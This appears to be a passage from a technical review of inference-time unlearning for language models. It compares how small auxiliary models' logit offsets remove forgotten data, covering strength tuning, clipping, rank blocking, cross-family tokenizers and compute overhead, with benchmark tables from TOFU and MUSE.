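In δ-Unlearning, the trainable copy learns its offset with α set to 1, so changing α afterwards rescales an offset that already has the intended size. Huang and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 5 on a system trained with gradient ascent. In one example, they asked it in which genre the invented author Hina Ameen writes, where the answer to be forgotten was geology. At 0.2 the system repeated the memorised sentence, and at 0.5 it gave the same answer in slightly different words. At 1 it replied fluently that she writes mythology. At 2 and 5 the replies no longer mentioned her, and the text broke down into non-words such as "introsvosity". At α = 5, ROUGE on the forget set fell below 10, compared with 38.9 for the retrained model, but the system was also useless for other questions.

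UCD and Divergence Decoding train their auxiliaries without reference to the target, so there is no particular reason for 1 to be the right strength. For UCD on MUSE News, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested four values:

| α | Verbatim memorization | PrivLeak (%) | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 56.96 | −100.0 | 44.25 | 42.64 |
| 0.1 | 53.29 | −100.0 | 44.44 | 43.14 |
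| 0.5 | 26.85 | −99.86 | 40.95 | 45.65 |
| 1.0 | 20.5 | 9.55 | 36.38 | 43.87 |
| Retrained model | 20.99 | 0 | 38.08 | 46.15 |

Raising α to 0.5 removes more than four-fifths of the excess copying but leaves PrivLeak almost unchanged. The forgotten passages are much less probable at this strength, but nearly all of them are still more familiar to the model than unseen articles. A developer who measured only copying could therefore choose a strength at which an outsider can still tell which articles were in the training data. At α = 1, PrivLeak jumps from one end of its scale to slightly past zero. The best α for PrivLeak is probably just below 1, but the sweep has no values between 0.5 and 1.

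Merchant and Levy ran a finer sweep on TOFU, using auxiliary models with one billion parameters and a forget set of 20 authors. The retrained model's aggregate score without privacy, 0.70, can be calculated from its other scores.

| α | Aggregate | Aggregate without privacy | Memorization | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
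| 1.3 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 1.4 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 4.0 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

The privacy score measures closeness to the retrained model, so it is low on both sides of the best strength. Between α = 1.5 and α = 2, it falls from 0.95 to 0.73, while utility drops by only 0.01. Over-unlearning therefore begins well before the system gets noticeably worse at anything else, so a utility test cannot detect it. The aggregate score also changes little with over-unlearning. It is 0.77 at α = 1.4 and 0.75 at α = 4.

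Merchant and Levy say that a broad range of settings gives results statistically indistinguishable from those of retraining. On TOFU with these auxiliaries, the range looks narrow. Of the 16 strengths they tested, only 1.4 and 1.5 bring all three scores close to the retrained model's.

The best value also depends on the measure. On MUSE News, with auxiliaries of 1.3 billion parameters, the best α was 0.8 for questions about the articles, 0.9 for verbatim memorization and about 1.5 for the balance between over- and under-unlearning. Since 1.5 was the highest value tested there, the optimum for that balance could be higher. Because the best value varies, a published α is a reasonable starting point for a search but a poor choice to use without one.

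### Only lowering scores

The ordinary offset raises some tokens and lowers others. Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested a clipped version, UCS (Unlearning via Contrastive Suppression), which keeps only the reductions. With a strength added, it is

log T(v) − α · max(log B(v) − log A(v), 0).

If the informed auxiliary favours a token more than the uninformed one does, the token loses score. Otherwise its score stays the same.

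Logits and log-probabilities give the same result in the unclipped formula, but can give different results once clipping is added. Clipping compares each difference between the auxiliaries with zero, so adding a constant to all of one model's scores can change the outcome. In the Baku example, the auxiliaries' raw logits differ by 4 for Baku and 0 for Paris and Rome, so clipping changes nothing. With log-probabilities, the informed model's score is only 1.06 higher than the uninformed model's for Baku, and 2.94 lower for Paris and Rome. Clipping sets the two negative differences to zero, and at α = 1 Baku still has a probability of 84%. Reaching the retrained model's 3.5% would take an α of about 5.7.

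The results show this weaker effect. On MUSE News with clean auxiliaries, UCS scored 46.7 on retained knowledge, against 43.9 for UCD and 46.2 for the retrained model, but its PrivLeak was −80%. On TOFU with 20 authors to forget, UCS had a ROUGE of 59.6 on the forget set, compared with 36.0 for UCD and 40.3 for the retrained model. These scores may partly reflect a strength setting that was too low for the clipped formula.

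Clipping is most useful when the uninformed auxiliary is unreliable, for example because it is a stand-in made with another unlearning method. Such a model may have lost knowledge it should have kept, so the tokens it favours are a bad guide to what the target should output. The clipped rule discards the offset's upward changes and uses the pair only to find tokens to suppress. This explains why UCS preserved retained knowledge better than UCD when Suriyakumar and colleagues used NPO to make the stand-in. With a clean uninformed model, the full offset is the better choice because the upward changes help predict what a retrained model would output instead.

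### Blocking a fixed number of tokens

The rank rule in Divergence Decoding replaces α with a whole number k. At each step, it ranks the vocabulary by b(v) − a(v), the informed auxiliary's logit minus the uninformed one's, and blocks the k highest-ranked tokens. All other tokens keep the target's scores. Merchant and Levy distinguish the target from the informed auxiliary only by a capital P and a small p, which are easy to confuse when copying the formula. Their prose and an earlier version of the work, *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025), both describe the adjustment as coming from the two small models. Ranking by the target's logit minus the uninformed auxiliary's would also wrongly block tokens that the target predicts better simply because it is larger.

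With k = 1, the rule removes Baku and leaves Paris with 73% and Rome with 27%. This is close to the retrained model, which gives Baku 3.5%. The rule cannot lower a token's probability by a moderate amount. It also blocks k tokens at every step, even in a soup recipe, where the differences between the auxiliaries are only noise. This usually does no harm, because the target was unlikely to produce those tokens, but occasionally one of them will be the right word for the recipe.

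Blocking suits a publisher who wants to stop copying, since it only has to keep the model from producing the next word of the original. On MUSE News, Merchant and Levy found that the rank rule did better than the graded offset on memorization, with k = 100 best for verbatim text, but slightly worse on questions.

The best k varies even more between settings than the best α. Merchant and Levy randomly split the dog classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, into a forget half and a retain half, and fine-tuned a copy of an image generator on each. They then asked for pictures of dogs from the forget half and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each picture showed the right class. GPT-4o mini's average probability of "yes" was 97% without adjustment and 20% at α = 1. With the rank rule, it was still 77% at k = 20 and fell to 20% only at k = 250. At k = 250, a second model preferred the adjusted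 picture to the original 20% of the time, compared with 38% at α = 1, where 50% would mean equal quality.

### Why the rank rule outscores retraining

With k = 20, the rank rule has an aggregate score of 0.85 on TOFU, higher than the retrained model's 0.78. This is because the aggregate is a harmonic mean of three scores, which is most sensitive to the lowest one. The effect of a small change in one score is inversely proportional to the square of that score. The retrained model scores 0.53 for memorization and 0.98 for privacy, so a small gain in memorization would raise its aggregate (0.98/0.53)² ≈ 3.4 times as much as an equal gain in privacy.

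A system that already matches the retrained model can therefore improve its aggregate by forgetting more, provided its privacy score falls no more than about three times as fast as its memorization score rises. The rank rule gains 0.27 on memorization and loses 0.17 on privacy and 0.08 on utility, so its aggregate is still higher even though all three scores move away from the retrained model's. An aggregate above the retrained model's is a warning of over-unlearning if the goal is to imitate that model faithfully, but it may be desirable if the goal is only suppression.

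The rank rule's privacy score of 0.81 was measured with a substitute for true blocking. True blocking gives a token zero probability, which makes the loss infinite on any passage that contains it and the privacy measures meaningless. Merchant and Levy therefore gave the k blocked tokens the kth-largest logit in the target's own distribution. With k = 20, a suppressed answer ends up level with the target's 20th choice. With k = 1, the substitute is the highest logit, so a memorised answer that already ranked first keeps its logit. This may explain why the privacy score at k = 1 is 0.38, the same as the untouched target's. A service that sets the probability to zero and returns log-probabilities would reveal more than these scores reflect, because users could see which tokens were blocked.

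### Keeping to plausible tokens

High strengths can produce gibberish because the offset is unreliable for tokens to which both auxiliaries give almost no probability. Suppose a meaningless word fragment has a target logit of −6, which gives it less than 0.002% of the probability in the Baku example. The informed auxiliary gives it a logit of −20 and the uninformed one a logit of −14. Both logits correspond to probabilities below one in three million, but their difference gives the fragment an offset of +6. At α = 1 the fragment gets 7% of the probability, at 1.5 it gets 66%, and at 2 it gets 98%. A vocabulary contains thousands of such tokens, so a strength that works well for the likely words can still cause the model to output one of them.

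Contrastive decoding, the 2022 method for improving generated text, has a safeguard against this. It considers only tokens that the large model rates at least a set fraction as probable as the top token, typically a tenth. Suriyakumar and colleagues mention 0.1 as the value of α in that work, but the number appears to be this fraction, not the strength of the adjustment. In UCD, where α does set the strength, a value of 0.1 removed almost nothing.

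Copying the safeguard unchanged would prevent unlearning. The target gives Baku 93.6%, and a tenth of that is 9.4%, so Paris at 4.7% and Rome at 1.7% would both be excluded, leaving only Baku however strong the adjustment. The target is most certain on memorised text, so a limit relative to the top token removes the most alternatives where they are most needed for unlearning. A fraction of one hundredth would keep all three cities, but it would fail if the target gave Baku 99.9%. Keeping a fixed number of candidates, such as the target's 50 most probable tokens, still removes most unreliable tokens and always leaves alternatives. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, 2026) offers some support from methods that alter weights, where acting on the few most probable tokens was largely enough.

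### Using entropy to guide the change

*Decoding-Unlearning* (Pu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids training auxiliary models. Its method, SEGUE, detects questions about the concepts to be forgotten with a probe, then uses entropy to guide the choice of tokens. Entropy, −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v), measures how uncertain a distribution is, in bits. It is zero when one token has all the probability. For the novelist's birthplace, the target's entropy is 0.40 bits and the retrained model's is 1.03 bits, because the retrained model has to guess.

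Entropy can help to separate facts from grammar. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), which describes a training method, reports that informative words tend to have higher entropy than structural ones such as "the", because more alternatives would fit. This pattern may not hold for memorised facts, since the target model may give "Baku" as high a probability as the "in" before it. The uninformed auxiliary should give a high probability only to "in". A developer could therefore apply the offset only where the uninformed auxiliary's entropy is high, so that structural words are not adjusted. Neither UCD nor Divergence Decoding includes this step.

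Pu and colleagues tested SEGUE on MUSE and on two datasets covering real entities and hazardous knowledge, and report that it outperformed most existing methods that work during generation. It suits a developer who cannot assemble complete forget and retain sets. However, its stated aim is to produce controllable non-factual answers rather than the answers a retrained model would give.

### Choosing α with held-out data

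Suriyakumar and colleagues and Merchant and Levy report the best strength from their sweeps, and neither describes a separate set of questions for choosing it. With one number to tune, this probably flatters the results only slightly, but a developer can avoid the problem at little cost:

1. Divide the forget set by author or document into a tuning half and a test half. The informed auxiliary still trains on both, because the system has to forget both. Only the choice of α is restricted to the tuning half.
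2. Set aside some retained material that closely resembles the forget set, and train neither auxiliary on it. It will show whether the offset damages neighbouring knowledge that the small models have not seen.
3. Run the target and both auxiliaries once over the tuning texts and store their logits. These do not depend on α, so a single pass is enough to calculate answer probabilities, truth ratios and membership tests for every strength.
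4. Score strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25, then use smaller steps around the best one. If the best value is at the end of the range, extend the range.
5. Generate answers at the two or three most promising strengths, with several samples per question, because Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, found that apparent forgetting under greedy decoding often fails when answers are sampled.
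6. Choose the strength whose separate scores come closest to the reference, and run the test half once.

For δ-Unlearning, it makes more sense to leave α at its training value and use the tuning half to decide when to stop training.

If suppression is the only goal, the developer can instead finish by raising α until answers about the set-aside material start to get worse, then return to the previous value. In the TOFU sweep, this would allow an α of 2 or somewhat more.

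### When there is no retrained model

A developer without a retrained model to compare with might choose the α that maximises forgetting and utility together. In the TOFU sweep, this would give more than double the correct α, with no sign of a problem. The aggregate without privacy keeps rising well beyond the best match to the retrained model and peaks at 0.85, at strengths between 3.3 and 3.5, where the privacy score is about 0.64.

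The target model can supply a better reference, because on text it was never trained on, it already behaves like a model trained without that text. If the developer has unseen articles from the same source and period as the forget set, the right α is the one at which a membership test can no longer separate the forgotten articles from the unseen ones (an AUC of 0.5). If the forgotten articles score as less likely to be training data than the unseen ones, the system over-unlearns. On MUSE News the retrained model's AUC was 0.47, so an AUC of 0.5 would give a PrivLeak of about 6%, just outside the accepted range.

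The same idea works for facts. The developer writes questions about invented or very recent novelists whom the target cannot know, with backgrounds similar to the forgotten novelists'. The target's average probability for the correct answers shows how well a large model guesses without the data. A suitable α lowers the average for questions about the forgotten novelists to that level, but not below it. The comparison needs many questions because a novelist's name or nationality can make a birthplace easy to guess.

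This reference becomes less reliable for famous material. A model trained without the Harry Potter novels would still learn a great deal about them from reviews and fan sites, whereas the target has learned nothing about an unpublished novel. Matching the target's behavior on the two would therefore remove too much. A developer with the target's weights can instead fine-tune a copy on invented documents, treat the original as the retrained model, and find the α that undoes the fine-tuning. That α may not carry over exactly to the real data, because the target learned it over a much longer training run.

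If none of this is possible, the developer can at least measure how much the choice affects the results. The analyst simulating trades before the 2008 crash could run the simulation at strengths of 1, 1.5 and 2. If the strategy makes money at one strength and loses it at another, the result depends on a setting the analyst cannot check, so the analyst cannot base a decision on the simulation.

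## Checking that a small model's offset fits the large model

Tuning α changes the size of the offset but not its relative values across tokens. If the small models lower the logit for "Baku" by the right amount but also lower the logit for "Paris", which retraining would have left alone, changing α scales both reductions together. A developer therefore needs to know whether the small models' offset resembles the change that retraining would make to the large model's logits.

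### The condition for an exact match

Suriyakumar and colleagues state a sufficient condition as Proposition 1 of their work on UCD. Write s(v) for the retrained model's logits, so that the change the target needs is s(v) − t(v). Suppose that for every token v

a(v) − b(v) = m · [s(v) − t(v)] + c,

where m is a positive number and c is a constant that is the same for all tokens. Then α = 1/m recovers the retrained model. The proof takes two lines:

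t(v) + (1/m) · [a(v) − b(v)] = t(v) + s(v) − t(v) + c/m = s(v) + c/m.

Softmax ignores c/m because every token has it, so the probabilities are those of the retrained model.

In the Baku example, where the small models supply −4 of the −6 needed, m is two-thirds and α is 1.5. If the auxiliaries were as large as the target and had the same training, a(v) would equal s(v) and b(v) would equal t(v), so α = 1 would work.

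Suriyakumar and colleagues write the condition in log-probabilities and leave out c, which makes it stricter than necessary. The small models change Baku's log-probability by −1.06 and that of each of the other two cities by +2.94, while retraining changes them by −3.28 and +2.72. The ratios of the small models' changes to those from retraining are 0.32 and 1.08. Because these differ, the example fails their version of the condition, even though α = 1.5 works perfectly.

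The same detail matters for the bounded version, which puts α between 1/c₂ and 1/c₁ when the ratio of supplied to needed change is between c₁ and c₂. This version covers only the tokens that the target favours more than the retrained model does. Baku is the only such token in the example, and its log-probability ratio of 0.32 would suggest an α of 3.1, which would give Baku a probability of 0.006% instead of 3.5%. Anyone who measures these ratios should first shift both sets of differences so that tokens unrelated to the forget set are at zero.

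### When the ratio varies

Even with that correction, the bound allows large errors. Suppose the ratios range from 0.5 to 1, so that α should be between 1 and 2, and the developer picks 1.4. A token that needs a change of −6 then gets anything from −4.2 to −8.4. Its odds against the other tokens can be up to six times too high or eleven times too low. The error grows with the size of the change, so it is worst for the data the target has learned best.

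The bound also doesn't cover the tokens that should gain probability. Suppose the small models' offsets are −4 for Baku, −1 for Paris and 0 for Rome, perhaps because the informed model has picked up a stray association with Paris. At α = 1.73, Baku gets the correct 3.5%, but Paris gets 31% instead of the retrained model's 70.5%, and Rome gets 65% instead of 25.9%. The system now usually answers Rome instead of Paris. Any α that put Paris back ahead of Rome would leave Baku far too probable.

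Proposition 1 requires one α for all tokens that could follow a given text. But m could differ between texts, and each token the system writes makes a new text, while the system uses the same α throughout. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the argument as an intuition for why UCD might work and acknowledge that they have no guarantees beyond this simple case. Experiments are needed to check whether real offsets come close to meeting the condition.

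### Auxiliaries of different sizes

Suriyakumar and colleagues paired 7B auxiliaries with a 13B target, and 13B auxiliaries with a 70B target. On the 70B model, with 20 TOFU authors to forget, they report a level of forgetting close to the retrained model's, and a utility of about 62%, compared with about 45% for the retrained model. They count the extra utility as a benefit, but it is evidence against transfer, because an offset that reproduced the effect of retraining would also have produced a utility of about 45%.

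Merchant and Levy provide a cleaner comparison, since they tested two sizes of auxiliary on the same 8B target, with 20 authors to forget.

| Auxiliaries | α | Aggregate | Memorization | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.5 (best) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3B | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 3B | 1.2 (best) | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 3B | 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
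| Retrained model | – | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

If Proposition 1 held exactly, a best α of 1.5 would mean that the 1B pair supplies 67% of the needed change, and a best α of 1.2 would mean that the 3B pair supplies 83%. An 8B pair would supply all of it. The best aggregate scores differ by less than the margin of error, so the larger auxiliaries needed a smaller α but hardly improved the offset's fit, at least by these scores. A developer who replaces a 1B pair with a 3B pair and keeps α at 1.5 will over-unlearn, as the drop in privacy to 0.75 shows.

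This pattern does not hold on MUSE News, where going from 1.3B to 2.7B auxiliaries improved results noticeably more than going from 1B to 3B did on TOFU, and the best α for questions rose from 0.8 to 1.0. An α below 1 suggests that the small models' offset is too large for the large model. A higher learning rate for the auxiliaries would probably have made the offset even larger. The right α therefore depends on both the size of the auxiliaries and how hard the developer trains them.

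δ-Unlearning is a special case, because Huang and colleagues train the offset through the target's own output. The small model only has to be capable of producing the right offset for that target, and nothing guarantees that the same offset will suit a different one. A provider who replaces the target with a newer version should expect to train the small model again.

### Auxiliaries that only count words

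Merchant and Levy also tried trigram models, which are not neural networks, as auxiliaries. A trigram model predicts each token from the two before it, using counts of three-token sequences in its training text. If a sequence never occurs in that text, the model uses counts of shorter ones. The researchers trained one model on text that included the forget set and another on the text to be kept, and used the difference between the two models' scores as the offset.

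The trigram pair did surprisingly well on some MUSE tests but failed almost completely on TOFU. Merchant and Levy found that most of the MUSE questions it succeeded on resembled the wording of the articles. A trigram model can recognise a passage it has counted, but it can't identify whom a question is about. After "The novelist was born in", it predicts the next word from "born in" alone. Those two words are the same for every author in TOFU, so the model has to treat the forgotten novelist and the retained ones alike.

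This makes trigrams a reasonable tool for a publisher who wants to stop word-for-word copying, especially since looking up a count adds almost no computation to running the target. For facts that a user can ask about in many ways, the auxiliaries have to respond to the question's meaning.

### Larger gaps in other tasks

Work outside unlearning has covered much wider size gaps. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) tried to approximate how a large model would behave after fine-tuning, without fine-tuning it. For Llama 2, they added the difference between the 7B chat and 7B base models to the 70B base model, which is the offset formula with α = 1. They did the same for a 65B Llama 1 model and a 180B Falcon model, again with 7B auxiliaries, so the largest size ratio was about 26 to 1.

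GPT-4 judged answers to everyday requests and to questions about science and history. On average, the combined system closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small chat model and the large one. It gained less in helpfulness, which improved mainly when the fine-tuning was done on a large model.

One of their examples is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model has learned that the answer should be a place, but not which place. The large base model has learned the city but might reply with the year of his birth. The small pair's offset favours places over years, and the large model's knowledge then determines the right place.

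Unlearning reverses these roles, because the small pair has to identify the fact. If the offset didn't specifically target Baku, the large model could still supply it. The success of Mitchell and colleagues is therefore only weak evidence that an offset can remove specific knowledge across the same gap in model size.

Their derivation is useful in another way. They treat fine-tuning as a search for the output distribution that earns the highest reward while staying close to the original model, and show that the log-ratio of the two small models can serve as the reward. In the notation used here, the adjusted distribution E is the one that maximises

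average of log[A(v)/B(v)] under E − (1/α) · KL(E ‖ T).

The second term penalizes moving away from the target, and a larger α weakens that penalty. This is true for any pair of small models, however poorly they match the target. It helps explain why an offset can preserve general ability and still differ from retraining. The formula keeps E close to T, but E comes close to the retrained model only if the offset transfers well.

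In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues attempted a harder change, which was to make a model reason at length, with backtracking and self-correction. Using their method, ThinkLogit, they took the logits of a 1.5B model trained to reason this way on 800,000 worked examples, subtracted the logits of the same model before that training, and added the difference to the logits of Qwen2.5-32B. They measured accuracy on five sets of mathematics and science problems, averaged over eight attempts per problem.

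| | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1.5B reasoning model alone | 32.5 |
| 32B target alone | 32.3 |
| 32B target with ThinkLogit | 40.2 |
| 32B target with ThinkLogit and a guide adapted to it | 41.7 |
| 32B model after full reasoning training (R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) | 57.2 |

The last row stands in for the retrained model, because it shows the effect of comparable training applied directly to a large model. ThinkLogit recovered about a third of that gain. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues emphasise a more favourable comparison, in which the adapted version closes 77% of the gap to another fully trained model, s1.1-32B. That figure uses an average of 44.5% for s1.1-32B, but that model's five scores in the same table average 50.5%, which would reduce the share to about 52%.

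The adapted guide in the fourth row was trained further on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, some written by the small model and some by the target. This taught it to correct the target's mistakes without disturbing what the target already did well. The guide also helped a 72B target it had not been trained with. A similar method for unlearning could be a compromise between training the auxiliaries alone and training them through the target's output, though nobody appears to have tested it.

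ThinkLogit also needed a warm-up, in which the target model wrote the first 100 tokens without the offset. When the offset was applied from the first token, the system repeated itself and accuracy dropped. An unlearning system can't delay the offset this way, because the answer it must withhold may be in the first few words.

### Auxiliaries with a different tokenizer

The need for a shared tokenizer seriously restricts anyone whose target model has no smaller models in its family. Merchant and Levy tested a way around this requirement, using auxiliary models from the OLMo, Gemma and Qwen families with a Llama target.

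Before the system runs, the procedure turns each auxiliary token back into text and looks for the same text in the target's vocabulary. If there is no exact match, it shortens the text from the end until it finds one. An auxiliary token can also match several target tokens that begin with it, and its offset then applies to all of them. The system stores the table of matches once, so using it adds almost no delay.

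Suppose the target has a single token for "Baku", but the auxiliaries write it as "Ba" followed by "ku". After "born in", the informed auxiliary gives "Ba" a high score, and the procedure applies the resulting penalty to every target token that starts with "Ba", including "Baku", "Bath" and "Baltimore". The auxiliaries distinguish Baku from Bath only at their next token, but by then the target has already written the whole word. If the retrained model would have guessed Bath, the system wrongly suppresses that answer.

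Merchant and Levy's TOFU scores do not support their conclusion that auxiliary models from other families give results close to those from the same family and competitive with other unlearning methods.

| Auxiliaries | Rule | Aggregate | Memorization | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B (same family) | Linear | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Llama 1B (same family) | Rank | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
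| OLMo 1B | Linear | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 1B | Rank | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 1B | Linear | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 1B | Rank | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 1.7B | Linear | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 1.7B | Rank | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

The best cross-family system has an aggregate score of 0.59. In the same study, NPO scored 0.67, and even plain gradient ascent with a tuned learning rate scored 0.63. Every cross-family system also lost at least a fifth of its utility, while preserving utility was the main strength of the same-family version. The claim may fit MUSE News better, because the questions there are simpler.

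The tokenizer may not be the only cause. The Llama auxiliaries were published checkpoints, whereas Merchant and Levy had to fine-tune the others themselves. They could have isolated the effect of the mapping by fine-tuning a Llama pair in the same way and comparing it with the other three. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues had a little more success across families. They used their Qwen guide on Llama-3.3-70B, matching each token to the one with the most similar spelling. Accuracy on 40 competition problems rose from 53.8% to 55.8%, or to 59.3% with the adapted guide. But the smaller gain is only about six more correct answers out of 320, and a rough mapping may preserve a reasoning style better than it preserves a name.

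A more exact solution is to combine the models one byte (roughly one English letter) at a time. The probability that the next letter is "B" is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways a model could continue with "B", whatever tokens it uses. Both families then predict the same units. In the example, the auxiliaries would barely change the scores of "B" and "a" but would lower the score of "k", so the large model could still write "Bath".

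*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) gives an algorithm for this conversion. It is slower because a four-byte token takes four predictions instead of one. Predicting the largest set of tokens that all the models share would be faster. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) applies a similar conversion to the offset formula, using the difference between two OLMo 1B models to make Llama-3.1-8B follow instructions. Neither paper tests unlearning, so for now a developer should choose auxiliaries with the target's tokenizer wherever they exist.

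### Where small models are likely to mislead

TOFU is a favourable case for transferring an offset from a small model to a large one. Each model learns the invented facts from the same sentences in a short round of fine-tuning, and most questions are directly about those facts. Real data differs in at least three ways.

A large model can infer facts that a small one cannot. Suppose the forget set never names Baku but mentions that the novelist grew up beside the Maiden Tower. The target may link the tower to Baku and give that answer. If the informed auxiliary doesn't make the link, its offset for Baku is close to zero and the probability of that answer stays at 94%. The opposite error arises if the clue about the tower is in the retain set. A large retrained model could then still answer Baku, but the small uninformed model could not, so the offset removes an answer that retraining would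 have kept.

The target also learns real data unevenly during its original training. A novel's opening line may appear on thousands of websites, while a sentence from chapter 12 appears only in the book. The informed auxiliary is fine-tuned on the book, where both appear equally often. Its offset therefore tends to be too weak for the famous line and too strong for the obscure one, and no single α suits both. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) used smaller training runs to predict which passages a large model would memorise. They judged the predictions by recall, the share of the large model's memorised passages that the smaller run identifies. Recall also suits unlearning, because the target can still recite a passage that the small models miss.

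The last difference is that a clean small model may not exist, which is why Suriyakumar and colleagues left out the Harry Potter part of MUSE. Suppose an available small model already knows the novelist's birthplace and gives Baku a logit of 3. Fine-tuning on the forget set raises this to 4, so the offset is −1 and the correct α is 6. If the model knew nothing about a second novelist before fine-tuning, her offset is −4, and an α of 6 turns it into −24. Contamination therefore shrinks the offset most for well-known facts, which are usually the ones a copyright holder cares about, and raising α to compensate damages everything else.

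### A direct test

All the results above compare finished systems by their scores. A more informative test would compare the two changes themselves, s(v) − t(v) and a(v) − b(v), at each token. This requires a retrained target, so it has to use models small enough to retrain, but for TOFU those models are already public. Merchant and Levy used Llama models trained on all 200 authors and on the 180 to be retained, in sizes of 1B, 3B and 8B. The test could run as follows:

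1. Collect answers about forgotten authors, paraphrases of those answers, answers about retained authors and some unrelated text. Include answers written by the retrained model, because a working system will produce text like that.
2. Run the full and the retrained 8B models over all of it, along with a small pair. At each position, calculate the needed change D(v) and the supplied change d(v) for every token.
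3. Weight the tokens by w(v), the average of the probabilities that the two large models give them. Otherwise the many thousands of tokens that neither would ever choose dominate the result. Shift D and d so that their weighted averages are zero, which removes the constant c.
4. Calculate the best strength for that position, α* = Σ w·D·d / Σ w·d², and the correlation ρ = Σ w·D·d / √(Σ w·D² · Σ w·d²).
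5. Apply the strength that the system would use everywhere, and measure the KL divergence between the result and the retrained model. Also count how often the two have the same most probable token.

The correlation describes the offset's shape, and the spread of α* shows how well a single strength can fit. A narrow spread around 1.5 on forgotten facts would be good evidence for Proposition 1. On text where the large models hardly differ, α* means little, so the developer should instead check that d is close to zero.

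The correlation alone is not enough to check the fit. With Baku, Paris and Rome weighted equally for simplicity, the faulty offset of −4, −1 and 0 has a correlation of 0.97 with the needed change, and at the best strength of 1.6 it lowers the KL divergence from 2.5 to 0.29. Yet the system still gives Rome a higher probability than Paris. Large corrections to memorised answers dominate both measures, so mistakes about what should replace those answers are easy to miss.

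The test also needs a second retrained model with a different random seed. Two retrained models won't produce exactly the same outputs, and a small pair can't be expected to match one of them more closely than they match each other. Repeating the test with the 1B pair on the 3B model, and then on the 8B model, would show whether the fit gets worse as the size gap widens.

No one appears to have published this comparison for unlearning. In the closest study, *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different collections of text. They found that a collection that lowered a small model's loss on a test generally lowered the largest model's loss too. Losses correlated strongly even for 57-million-parameter models, which used 175 times less compute than the largest, and sometimes even when the small model's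 answers were no better than guesses.

The exceptions matter more for unlearning. Correlations were lower on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests, where the smallest models predicted the largest poorly. The correlation also held for most individual examples on HellaSwag, but it was much less consistent on SQuAD. A forget set consists of individual facts, so an average over a whole test can hide failures on the facts to be forgotten. Khaddaj and colleagues also changed the entire training collection, whereas unlearning removes a small part of it. They compared losses, which depend only on the probability of the correct text, so two models can have the same loss but assign completely different probabilities to the alternatives.

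Their set-up would still suit the case that TOFU leaves out. A researcher could train models of 57 and 760 million parameters from scratch, with and without a chosen set of documents, and run the token-by-token test on them. If some documents appeared once and others a hundred times, the results would show how much the best α depends on repetition. A developer who can't afford this can at least run the TOFU version in the target's own model family. They should treat a good result as an upper limit on how well the offset will fit data from the target's original training.

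## Counting the cost of use, and deciding when to distill

Even when an offset fits the target well, using it takes extra computation, memory and time, because the auxiliary models must process every token in the target's input and output. These three do not rise together. With enough hardware, a provider can nearly eliminate the delay, but the extra computation continues for as long as the auxiliaries run. Distillation removes that computation by training the target to reproduce the adjusted output on its own.

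### Added compute

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A target with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token. Two auxiliaries with n parameters each raise this to 2(N + 2n), a relative increase of

4n / 2N = 2n/N.

ULD has only one assistant, so its increase is n/N. The published set-ups differ widely:

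| Method | Target | Auxiliaries | Added compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-Unlearning, UCD | 13B | two of 7B | 108% |
| Divergence Decoding | 8B | two of 3B | 75% |
| UCD | 70B | two of 13B | 37% |
| Divergence Decoding | 8B | two of 1B | 25% |
| ULD | 7B | one of 1.3B | 19% |
| δ-Unlearning | 7B | two of 0.5B | 14% |

On the 8B target, the best aggregate score with the linear offset was 0.79 for the 3B pair and 0.78 for the 1B pair. With the rank rule, both pairs reached 0.85. Using the larger pair therefore tripled the added compute for almost no benefit. Huang and colleagues note that the relative overhead shrinks when the same small models serve a larger target. Two 7B models add 108% to a 13B target but would add only 20% to a 70B one, although the offset might fit the larger model less well.

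Merchant and Levy compared the formula with measured computing time for more than 1,200 combinations of target and auxiliaries, on machines with eight H100 or eight B200 processors. They added up the processor time of all three models and divided the total by the target's. The results were close to 2n/N. They included only auxiliary pairs whose combined size was no larger than the target's, which rules out two 7B models with a 13B target.

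### Latency

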